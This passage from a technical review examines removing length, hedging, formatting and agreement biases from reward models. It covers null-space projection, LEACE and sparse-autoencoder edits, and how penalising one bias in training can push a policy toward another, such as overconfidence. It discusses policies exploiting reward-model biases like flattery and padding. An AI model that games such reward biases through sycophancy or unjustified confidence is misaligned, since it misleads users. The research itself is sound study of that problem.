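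$$h' = h - C\,G^{+}D\,C^{\top}h$$

where $G^{+}$ is the inverse of $G$ (or the pseudoinverse, if $G$ has no inverse) and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each concept to erase and a 0 for each concept to keep. The paper uses only ones and zeros, but fractions work too. With entries of 1 and 0.5, the formula leaves exactly 0 along length and 0.5 along confidence, whichever comes first.

This is the counterpart of subtracting partial reliances and has the same weakness. To erase length while leaving confidence alone, the formula subtracts $1.56p_L$ and adds $0.94p_C$. At an overlap of 0.99, these coefficients grow to about 50, so a small error in the length or confidence direction would produce a large error in the edit. Removing the whole plane spanned by the two directions never increases an activation's norm, but it also deletes anything else the model represents in that plane.

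### Length, hedging and position in five reward models

Fein and colleagues, who presented their work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested three Skywork models, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on DeBERTa. In the length test, each model scored an incorrect solution against a correct one, which was either concise or padded. A model without length bias should be equally accurate in both cases. These are the accuracies before and after deletion of the length direction, in per cent:

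| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The same procedure reduced both the older model's preference for padding and the newer models' penalty on it. DeBERTa's accuracy ended slightly below chance in both columns, so its earlier high accuracy on padded answers had come almost entirely from their length. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

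The edit affected the bias against hedging more strongly. Before the edit, opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model. Afterwards the drop was at most 1.8 points, and two models slightly favoured the hedged version. The edit also made Skywork-Qwen-8B's preference for direct answers more informative about whether it had ranked the right answer first. On a broad knowledge test, it had preferred direct answers about 99% of the time whether or not it ranked the right answer first. After the edit, it preferred them 70% of the time when it ranked the right answer first and 50% when it didn't.

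The method removed bias towards certain positions in a list of options less completely. On multiple-choice maths questions, the spread in accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa and from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI's model. Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve.

Fein and colleagues then measured general accuracy on RewardBench 2. The average fell from 70.1% at baseline to 69.3% after they deleted all the directions together. Their non-inferiority test, with a margin of 5 points, ruled out a loss that large. The margin is generous, because it roughly equals the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a model could pass the test and still lose several places. The largest actual loss was much smaller, at 1.9 points for AllenAI's model, and one model lost nothing.

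Removing several directions together can also shrink the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure because it depends only on which answer scores higher. In one Skywork model, deleting the length, position and hedging directions reduced the average gap between good and bad answers from 20.2 points to 5.0. In reinforcement learning with an unchanged penalty $\beta$, the edited scores would push the policy only about a quarter as hard, so the developer would have to rescale them before comparing the edited and original reward models in training.

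Deleting the length direction alone raised the correlation between score and length for all four newer models on RewardBench 2, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI's. In the controlled test, the same edit brought the scores of padded and concise answers closer together, so the higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the bias got worse. Fein and colleagues interpret the rise as the removal of an excessive penalty on long answers. That fits the controlled test, but human ratings showing how much of the benchmark's correlation reflects quality would make the interpretation more convincing.

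### Deletion strength in the confidence test

Fein and colleagues also varied the strength, and this experiment shows why a developer might want unequal ones. They appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to an answer and recorded which version scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer high confidence on questions where it ranks the correct answer first and low confidence where it doesn't. They estimated one direction per confidence level, made the directions perpendicular with Gram-Schmidt, and deleted them at a common strength. The table gives the rank correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness, so higher is better:

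| Reward model | No edit | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full deletion doubled the correlation for both Qwen-based models but cut it by more than half for both Llama-based ones. The Llama-based models were already better calibrated, so their confidence directions probably carried more real information, and deleting them completely overcorrected. At a strength of 1.5, the edit reverses the component, and the correlation fell to almost nothing in every model that had a correlation before.

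The right strength therefore differs between models, and a developer needs questions with known answers to find it. The right strength also differs between biases. For AllenAI's model, full strength closed most of the length gap, while half strength worked best for confidence. A developer who combined those two settings would face the order problem shown in the last rows of the first table. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using a strength of 1 in all their other experiments.

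### Selecting among 64 answers

A correction can appear to work on pairs of answers and still fail when the reward model chooses among many. To test this for length, Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model and measured the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. On the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, deleting the length direction reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.10 to 0.04.

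On the same candidates, Huang and colleagues' local regression left the within-prompt correlation between length and reward at 0.12, although it reduced the correlation pooled across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. The pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts, because some prompts call for longer answers than others and their scores may differ too. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt. A calibration curve fitted to the pooled data can therefore remove the overall trend and still leave or even create a trend among the candidates for a single prompt.

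Answer quality improved less clearly. The answers chosen by the edited reward models had a length-controlled win rate above 50% against those chosen by the unedited ones for four of the five models, and the rate averaged 51.1% across all five. For AllenAI's model it was 46.2%, significantly worse than no edit. On maths problems, where the answers can be checked, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

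The way Fein and colleagues estimated the length direction may help explain the result for AllenAI's model. For AlpacaEval, they used the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. Unlike padded and concise versions of one solution, these answers can also differ in quality, so the direction may have contained some quality information. They did not test this. Under best-of-N selection, they tested removing only the length direction, so the experiment doesn't show how removing several directions together would perform there.

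### Deleting agreement with the user

Removing a direction did not fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built the direction by comparing replies that agreed with an answer suggested by the user against replies that disagreed. They measured two rates. Wrongful agreement is how often a wrong suggestion misleads a model that would otherwise have ranked the correct answer first. Rightful agreement is how often a correct suggestion helps a model that would otherwise have been wrong.

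Averaged over the five models and four datasets, deleting the direction reduced wrongful agreement from 44% to 38%, but also reduced rightful agreement from 51% to 27%. AllenAI's model fared worst on the maths questions, where rightful agreement fell from 96% to 28% while wrongful agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

Agreement is a partly informative feature because it deserves credit only when the user is right. The correct adjustment therefore depends on agreement and truth together, but projecting along one direction applies the same rule whether the user is right or wrong. A developer could delete a separate direction for wrongful agreement if the activations carried one, but Fein and colleagues found little sign of it. They trained linear classifiers to tell wrongful from rightful agreement and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of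 wrongful agreement above a random example of rightful agreement. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5.

### Refitting a classifier after each deletion

Fein and colleagues obtained those figures with iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict a feature from the activations, deletes the direction of the classifier's weights, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until prediction fails. It can therefore remove a feature that the model encodes along several directions. One deletion lowered the AUC for length from 0.996 to 0.509 in AllenAI's model, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 in the smallest Skywork model, where much of the length information remained.

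Refitting brings back the order problem when a developer wants to remove more than one feature. A difference of means is safe in this respect. If the developer deletes the length direction and then re-estimates confidence on the edited activations, the new difference of means is the old one minus its overlap with length, which is exactly what Gram-Schmidt would have produced. A trained classifier behaves differently because its weights also depend on how the activations vary within each group. In linear discriminant analysis, for example, the weights are

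$$v \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the groups. Deleting a direction changes $\Sigma$ as well as the means, so the refitted weights can point outside the plane of the two original directions. Removing length first and removing confidence first can then delete different planes.

A classifier may also pick the wrong direction at the first step. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this under conditions that should favour INLP. They assume that the activations store the unwanted concept and the task features in separate coordinates, and that the concept's coordinates predict it perfectly, so an ideal classifier would ignore the task features. But if the task features also separate examples with the concept from those without it among the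 examples closest to the boundary, a classifier trained to maximise the margin will put some weight on the task features, because tilting the boundary widens the margin.

Projection can create a length bias in a reward model that had none. In an invented example, a reward model has one coordinate for quality and one for length, and its head outputs only the quality coordinate, so it has no length bias. Two equally good answers, one long and one short, sit at (1, 2) and (1, −2). If the length classifier's weights are (0.6, 0.8), tilted partly toward quality, projecting out that direction moves the long answer to (−0.32, 0.24) and the short one to (1.6, −1.2). The head now scores the short answer 1.92 points higher.

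Further projections can't repair this, because all activations now lie on a single line that mixes quality with length, and removing that line leaves nothing. Kumar and colleagues show more generally that later projections cannot undo the damage from the first, and that enough of them can erase all the information in the activations. In their experiments on language inference, sentiment, tweets and synthetic data, INLP removed more of the task features as the correlation between task and concept grew, until the classifier was guessing at random.

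The theorem concerns classifiers trained for a wide margin, so it does not apply directly to difference-of-means probes. These probes can also tilt toward quality, but only if the two groups of answers differ in average quality. Using matched pairs reduces that risk, but comparing the longest and shortest sampled answers does not.

Removing even an accurately identified feature can harm a model's performance. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compared two features in a language inference task, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The first feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they added to some sentences and artificially linked to one label. The second was lexical overlap, the share of words in one sentence that also occur in the other. Overlap alone doesn't determine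 the correct label, but changing an overlapping word often changes the label. For example, "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The teacher paid the doctor" does not.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data in which neither exclamation marks nor overlap predicted the label, and then applied INLP. Removing the exclamation-mark feature had little effect on accuracy. Overlap remained detectable until about 300 iterations, and when it became hard to detect, accuracy on the worst-affected examples dropped sharply. They explain that the model combines overlap with other information, so deleting overlap destroys those combinations too. In a reward model, the same plausibly holds for agreement with the user, and for list formatting when the structure helps the reader.

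### Erasing several features with one formula

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated training of classifiers with a formula. Its goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the feature from the activations better than a constant guess can. The paper proves that, for a feature with distinct categories, this is equivalent to giving every category the same average activation, and also to zero covariance between the activations and the feature. By this standard, deleting a difference of means already guards a yes-or-no feature on the data used to estimate it. LEACE achieves the same guarantee with the smallest average change to the activations:

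$$h' = h - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}\,W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they have equal variances and no correlations. $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between the activations and the feature $z$, and $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ picks out the part of the rescaled activations that covaries with $z$. The formula scales that part back with $W^{+}$ and subtracts it. Simply deleting a direction is, according to *MidSteer* (2026), a special case of LEACE in which the activations already have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, which is seldom true of real activations.

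The feature $z$ can be a vector, so a developer could include length, hedging and formatting in it and erase all three at once, without choosing an order. Erasing them one at a time gives the same final result if the developer re-estimates the formula on the edited activations after each step, because each step is then a Gram-Schmidt step in the rescaled coordinates. But two LEACE edits estimated separately on the original activations would interfere with each other.

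Joint erasure in the last layer is closely related to joint regression on the finished score. If the activations encode length and confidence exactly and linearly, applying a linear head after LEACE gives the same score, up to a constant, as subtracting both partial reliances from the finished score. Both methods also remove any real quality that rises with length.

A successor called SPLICE tries to protect such information. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE. The edit must remove all covariance between the activations and the unwanted feature $z$, and must leave their covariance with a task label $y$ exactly as it was:

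$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy}$$

Holsteg and colleagues prove that all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions if the developer then retrains the last layer without regularisation. The choice of projection generally matters when the last layer stays frozen, as the reward head does in Fein and colleagues' experiments.

Choosing $y$ is difficult for a reward model because nobody observes the natural choice, the true reward. Human preferences are available, but annotators favour some lists and flattery, so preserving covariance with their choices would preserve part of the bias. SPLICE also requires the directions tied to $y$ to be separate from those tied to $z$. If correctness and agreement with the user share a direction, SPLICE cannot preserve one and remove the other.

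Linear guardedness also allows a feature to remain predictable within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts the global condition with one that applies separately within each category of the task. Suppose one number in the activations rises with length among correct answers and falls with length among incorrect ones. Its overall covariance with length could be zero, so LEACE would not change it, yet the head could still reward length in correct answers and penalise it in incorrect ones. The paper also points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the group means are equal. An AUC above 0.5 after erasure therefore doesn't prove that the formula failed.

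### Switching off features of a sparse autoencoder

All these methods delete directions that a developer estimates from labelled answers. Another approach uses directions already learned by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs an activation by combining a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

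Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used existing autoencoders to reduce format bias in six reward models based on Llama 3.1. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and measured how much more strongly each feature responded to the Markdown version. They scored each feature $j$ by

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar{\mu}_j}{\bar{\sigma}_j + \epsilon}$$

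where $\bar{\mu}_j$ is the average difference in response, $\bar{\sigma}_j$ is its variance across pairs (both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means a strong and consistent response to formatting. They set the ten highest-scoring features to zero, looking only at the first ten layers because the autoencoders reconstructed later layers poorly.

Their test, RM-Bench, has a Hard part in which the wrong answer has the better formatting and an Easy part in which the right answer does. The edit raised average accuracy on Hard by 7.3 points and lowered it on Easy by 5.1. Where both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by about 1 point. The average gap between Easy and Hard fell from 42 points to about 30, so the edit reduced format-based differences but did not eliminate them, contrary to what Sun and colleagues conclude.

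They also argue that sparse features are necessary, because a simpler edit reduced the models to near-random accuracy. That edit subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every answer, in each of the layers. Subtracting a fixed vector alters even plain answers, which have no formatting to remove, whereas null-space projection removes only as much of a direction as a given answer contains. On one model, the subtraction reversed the bias, giving 21% accuracy on Easy and 82% on Hard. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether sparse features work better than the projections of Fein and colleagues.

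Sun and colleagues took features found in one model and switched them off in five others. This improved accuracy on Hard, but the amount of accuracy lost elsewhere varied. In the Tulu reward model, accuracy on Hard rose from 34% to 62%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 92% to 54% and overall accuracy dropped by 6.5 points. The change overcorrected for formatting, since the model now did better when the wrong answer had the nicer formatting.

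One advantage of sparse features for removing several biases is that setting two groups of features in the same layer to zero gives the same result in either order, provided the developer chooses both groups before editing anything. Choosing the second group after zeroing the first could lead to a different selection. Zeroing a feature leaves other features that point in similar directions, so some of the bias may remain. Sun and colleagues tested politeness as a second bias, separately from formatting. Adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the edit raised it to 66.0%. They did not report the effect of zeroing the features for both biases together.

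## How optimisation moves from a corrected bias to an uncorrected one

Editing a reward model's finished scores changes how it ranks a fixed set of answers. If developers only need that ranking, the edit has no further effect. Usually, though, they then retrain the reward model or train a policy against the corrected score. If they retrain the reward model after suppressing one feature, it can put more weight on a correlated feature. If they train a policy, it produces new answers in which untargeted features can change along with the corrected one, even if the reward model's weights stay fixed.

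### Suppressing one of two shortcuts in an image classifier

Researchers first measured this problem in image classifiers, where they can control how well each misleading cue predicts the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car onto a background and placing another object beside it. The classifier must classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. In the training images, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and objects, such as forest roads and cows, in the same proportions. In the test images, neither cue predicts the type of car.

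The two cues are independent given the label, so among urban cars an alley doesn't change the probability of a fire hydrant. Across the whole training set, the cues still have a correlation of 0.81 because both are correlated with the label. Both cues match the car in 90.25% of training images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy drops when one or both cues point to the wrong type of car. The table compares standard training with two corrections that need labels for the cue they suppress. Subsampling discards images until the labelled cue no longer predicts the type of car. Domain-independent training fits a separate output layer for each value of the labelled cue. Drops are in percentage points, and a negative figure means accuracy rose.

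| Training method | Labelled cue | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Subsampling | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Domain-independent | Background | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

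Labelling only one cue increased the drop for the other cue by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9 in all four methods tested this way. With labels for both cues, all four methods reduced both drops.

The measure Li and colleagues use doesn't quite support their conclusion that suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on the other. When only the object misleads, the background still points to the right answer, and a standard classifier can use it to offset the object. Suppressing the background removes that help, so accuracy on these images falls even if the weight on the object stays the same. A classifier that ignores the background should do equally badly whether or not the background misleads. The table roughly fits this, since the last two columns differ by less than 2 points with the background labelled. Suppressing the background helped when both cues misled, cutting the drop from 69 points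 to 36 or 25. The extra errors when only the object misleads are real, but some or all of them may come from losing a helpful cue.

Some methods use no labels and infer the shortcut from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. Here, which shortcut got worse depended on how long that network had trained. After one epoch (one pass through the data), its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. A method called EIIL then cut the background drop to 4.2 points, but the object drop rose to 24.7. After two epochs, the network followed both cues about equally, and EIIL cut the object drop to 6.8 points while the background drop rose to 21.5.

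The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, carry a watermark, and networks use it to recognise cartons. Altering the texture of training images reduced the networks' reliance on texture, but adding a watermark to the test images then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30 before the change in training. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the 6-point difference corresponds to three pictures.

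### When refitting raises the weight on another feature

In linear regression, a formula gives the exact change in weight. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) derived it in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* because they wanted a classifier that relies heavily on spurious features, so that its mistakes would identify the training examples that contradict those features. In one bird dataset, for example, about 95% of waterbirds appear against water. If a developer deletes the information about the bird and trains a classifier on the rest, the classifier has to rely on the water.

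Their full model predicts the label $y$ from core features $C$ and a spurious feature $s$:

$$y = C\beta + \gamma s + \varepsilon$$

They then project some of the core features out and fit the regression again. The new weight on the spurious feature is

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^{\top} r_o}{r_s^{\top} r_s}$$

Here $r_o$ is what the deleted features contributed to the prediction, and $r_s$ is the spurious feature, each after subtracting what the remaining core features can predict. The weight rises if the two are positively correlated and falls if they are negatively correlated. Economists call the extra term omitted-variable bias.

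On the bird data, the classifier trained this way misclassified 80.4% of the examples in the worst-affected group, and 44.3% of the examples it flagged belonged to that group. An earlier method flagged 78.6% of the group, but only 24.1% of the examples it flagged belonged there. These results fit the prediction that deleting the bird makes a classifier depend more on the background.

Zhu and colleagues delete useful features, but the same algebra applies to spurious ones. In the earlier example, the score gives a bonus of 1 for length and 0.5 for confidence, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose annotators' ratings contain those bonuses and a developer fits a linear reward model that cannot use length. Its weight on confidence is $0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.1$, because confidence partly predicts length. Subtracting the length bonus from a frozen score would have left the weight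 at 0.5. With a correlation of −0.6, the refitted weight would be −0.1, and the model would slightly penalise confidence. The refitted weights equal the marginal reliances calculated earlier, because a model that cannot use length cannot hold it fixed.

The formula applies to least squares, but reward models usually train with a logistic loss, which can respond differently when a cue is removed. In UrbanCars, if the car is ignored and the label and both cues are coded as +1 or −1, least squares gives each cue a weight of about 0.5, and refitting without one cue raises the other's weight to 0.9. An ideal logistic classifier instead adds $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ to the log-odds for each cue, and removing one cue doesn't change the other's contribution, because the cues are independent given the label. Length and list formatting are unlikely to be independent given which answer won, so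 a retrained reward model may well shift weight between them, though the formula doesn't give the size of that shift.

### A length penalty that made a language model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when the reward model stays fixed and only the policy trains. Their policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, and one of the Skywork reward models based on Llama scored its answers. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The corrected score was

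$$s'(x,y) = s(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. They tried $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, and trained for 600 steps with $\beta = 0.02$. At the strongest setting, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
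| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | – | Unchanged |
| Rate of sycophantic answer changes | – | No significant change |

The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended. Stated confidence exceeded TriviaQA accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with it. Accuracy was 15 points lower with the penalty and confidence was 4 points higher, so the policy became more overconfident mainly because it got more questions wrong.

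Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Training without the penalty left confidence, its AUC and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so they infer that the penalty, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the change.

### Whether the penalty redirected pressure or removed hedges

The unpenalised runs support that inference, but they don't show how the penalty had its effect. Hedges use tokens, so the policy can reduce the penalty by dropping them, even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's score.

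A linear model in the paper's appendix makes it possible to compare the two explanations. Suppose length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the starting policy's answers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation $\rho$. The score gives them bonuses $a$ and $b$, and quality is unrelated to either. The optimal policy then has

$$\text{mean length} = \frac{a + \rho b}{\beta}, \qquad \text{mean confidence} = \frac{b + \rho a}{\beta}$$

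Reducing the length bonus by $\delta$ changes mean confidence by $-\rho\delta/\beta$. The confidence bonus $b$ doesn't appear in this expression, so confidence can rise without any reward for it.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, and $\rho = -0.6$ because hedging makes answers longer. The table compares a reward model that gives bonuses for both features with one whose scores depend on neither. In each case the developer subtracts 1 point per standard deviation of length.

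| Reward model | Mean length, before → after | Mean confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses of 1 for length and 0.5 for confidence | 0.7 → −0.3 | −0.1 → 0.5 |
| No bonus for either | 0 → −1 | 0 → 0.6 |

In the experiment, confidence stays near the starting model's level without the length penalty and rises when the penalty is applied. This pattern would appear whether the reward model favours both length and confidence or neither. If it favours both, the length bonus encourages long, hedged answers, which cancels the confidence bonus until the penalty removes the length bonus. This is close to what Lamparth and colleagues mean by redirected pressure. If it favours neither, the penalty raises confidence just by removing hedges. Training without the penalty lengthens answers only in the first case, so comparing their length with that of the starting model's answers would help to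 tell the two cases apart.

Other evidence about this reward model is mixed. Fein and colleagues found that it scores a direct wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with a hedge, so it rewards confidence. But on maths questions it already penalised padding, so there may have been little length bonus to remove. On the broader RewardBench 2, its scores still rose with length (correlation 0.27).

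Neither case explains the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may leave the policy less room to work towards an answer, which could hurt on TriviaQA and matter less on MMLU, where it only has to choose an option. But a trivia answer takes only a few words, and cutting 34 tokens out of 204 need not remove it. A researcher could delete the hedging direction from the reward model and repeat the training with the length penalty. If confidence still rose, the rise would not require the reward model's preference for confidence. The researcher could also ask the unpenalised policy to answer in about 170 tokens. If its accuracy also fell to 0.41, brevity alone would explain the loss.

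The same reasoning suggests that a length penalty could increase flattery. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to posts describing conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that sided with the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty would favour them. The training experiment showed no significant change in sycophancy, but it measured how often the policy changed its answer, which is a different behaviour from siding with the poster.

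Removing a length bonus can also increase the optimisation pressure on the features that remain in the score. Standard GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose quality, length and confidence are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the length and confidence bonuses are again 1 and 0.5. Removing the length bonus reduces the score's standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.12. Dividing by this smaller number gives the remaining features more weight, so with $\beta = 1$ mean confidence rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and mean quality rises in the same proportion, from 0.67 to 0.89. Best-of-N selection behaves similarly because it uses only the order of the scores. A penalty large enough to increase the spread of the scores instead weakens the pressure towards quality.

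### A taxonomy of outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy $\pi$ trained on the original score with the policy $\pi'$ trained on the corrected one. They use two quantities:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j], \qquad \Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

$\Delta_j$ is the change in the average of spurious feature $\phi_j$, for every listed spurious feature except the one the developer corrected. $\Delta J$ is the change in average true reward $R$.

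| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | At least one other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

If TriviaQA accuracy is used as a proxy for true reward, the length-penalty experiment is a case of harmful substitution. The term describes the outcome, so it applies whether the penalty redirected optimisation pressure or removed hedges directly.

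In real data no average stays exactly the same, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds a margin based on its standard error. They don't widen the margin when they track more features, so it becomes more likely that one will cross it by chance. They then count the correction as substitution or contaminated success. They accept this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real case.

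The definitions count a fall in another bias as a change, just as they count a rise. In the linear example with a correlation of +0.6, removing the length bonus lowers mean length from 1.3 to 0.3 and mean confidence from 1.1 to 0.5. Both biases have become weaker in the policy's answers and true reward hasn't changed, yet this counts as neutral substitution in the table. To tell whether optimisation moved to another bias, one also needs the sign of $\Delta_j$.

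The classification also ignores changes in the corrected feature. If length is unrelated to both confidence and quality, removing the length bonus makes answers one standard deviation shorter and changes nothing else. The classification counts this as no effect, even though a developer who wanted shorter answers would call it a success.

The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer uses to estimate the correction. In one simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the length bonus is a curve, $L + L^2$, and longer answers tend to be slightly better. The estimated slope is 1 on answers of average length, and subtracting it lowers true reward by 0.10. On answers centred 1.5 standard deviations below average, the estimated slope is −1.4, so subtracting it rewards length and raises true reward by 0.14. Confidence changes in both cases, so the first correction is harmful substitution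 and the second is contaminated success, although the reward model and the starting policy are the same. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can reliably distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection.

### Newer reward models that penalise correct but wordy answers

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried real information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues suggest testing this by applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction improves true reward, the full correction was too strong. Otherwise, scaling it down won't help.

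The clearest example is the length penalty that Fein and colleagues found in several newer reward models, which sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. A reader may reasonably dislike padding but should still prefer the correct answer.

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to developers curating the training data against long answers. This is plausible, but they did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without the curation. Lamparth and colleagues also classify the result as overcorrection, but note that a shift to some unmeasured feature would fit the data too. For example, the models might have come to reward answers that pack more information into each sentence, which would also penalise padding.

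### How a second correction inherits the first one's error

The Skywork model used in the length-penalty experiment shows how a developer could make overcorrection worse. On RewardBench 2 its scores rise with length, so a developer who checks only that correlation would conclude that the model is still biased towards long answers and add a penalty. But on maths questions the model already scores some short wrong answers above long correct ones, and the new penalty would make that error worse.

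Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied the local regression of Huang and colleagues to the newer reward models. The regression removed nearly all of the pooled correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models ended up with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. In a separate test on maths questions, accuracy under best-of-N selection fell by 3.6 points for one model.

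The null-space projection of Fein and colleagues is less likely to repeat an earlier mistake, because the reward head's weights determine the direction of the correction. On RewardBench 2, the same edit raised the correlation between score and length in the newer models but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older DeBERTa model.

An error in the correction for one bias can also make another bias worse. In the linear example with bonuses of 1 for length and 0.5 for confidence, a correlation of −0.6 and $\beta = 1$, suppose the starting policy's average length and confidence are about right. After training, answers are 0.7 standard deviations too long. The developer subtracts $1.5L$, which is $0.5L$ more than the actual bonus, and trains again from the same starting policy. The score is now $q - 0.5L + 0.5C$, and answers are 0.8 standard deviations too short and 0.8 too confident.

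The developer sees the overconfidence and treats it as a new bias. Bringing average confidence back to normal takes a penalty of $0.8C$, so the score becomes

$$q - 0.5L - 0.3C$$

Average confidence now looks right only because two errors cancel. The excess length penalty raises confidence by 0.3, and the new confidence penalty lowers it by the same amount. Of two answers with equal quality and length, the more confident one now scores lower, even when its confidence is justified. If the developer had undone the excess length penalty first, average confidence would have fallen to 0.5, and they could then have removed just the actual bonus.

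In this linear model, the developer can still recover by readjusting the length penalty, then the confidence penalty, and so on, each time until that feature's average looks right. Each pair of adjustments multiplies the errors by 0.36, the same rate as for repeated subtraction from a fixed score. But each adjustment now requires another training run, and the developer has to know the right average length and confidence. The developer could detect the excess length penalty after the first run by estimating both partial reliances from the new policy's answers before changing either penalty.

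## Training against several named biases at once

A developer who can list the likely biases in advance can address them without waiting for each one to appear in the policy's answers. Joint regression can subtract several listed biases from a score the reward model has already produced. Other methods change what the reward model learns, by rebalancing its training data or adding penalties to its loss, and treat all the listed biases in one training run. The developer then doesn't have to choose which bias to remove first, but the biases still depend on one another. Treating each feature separately can miss a bias towards a combination of features, while covering every combination requires far more data.

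### Balancing length and lists separately

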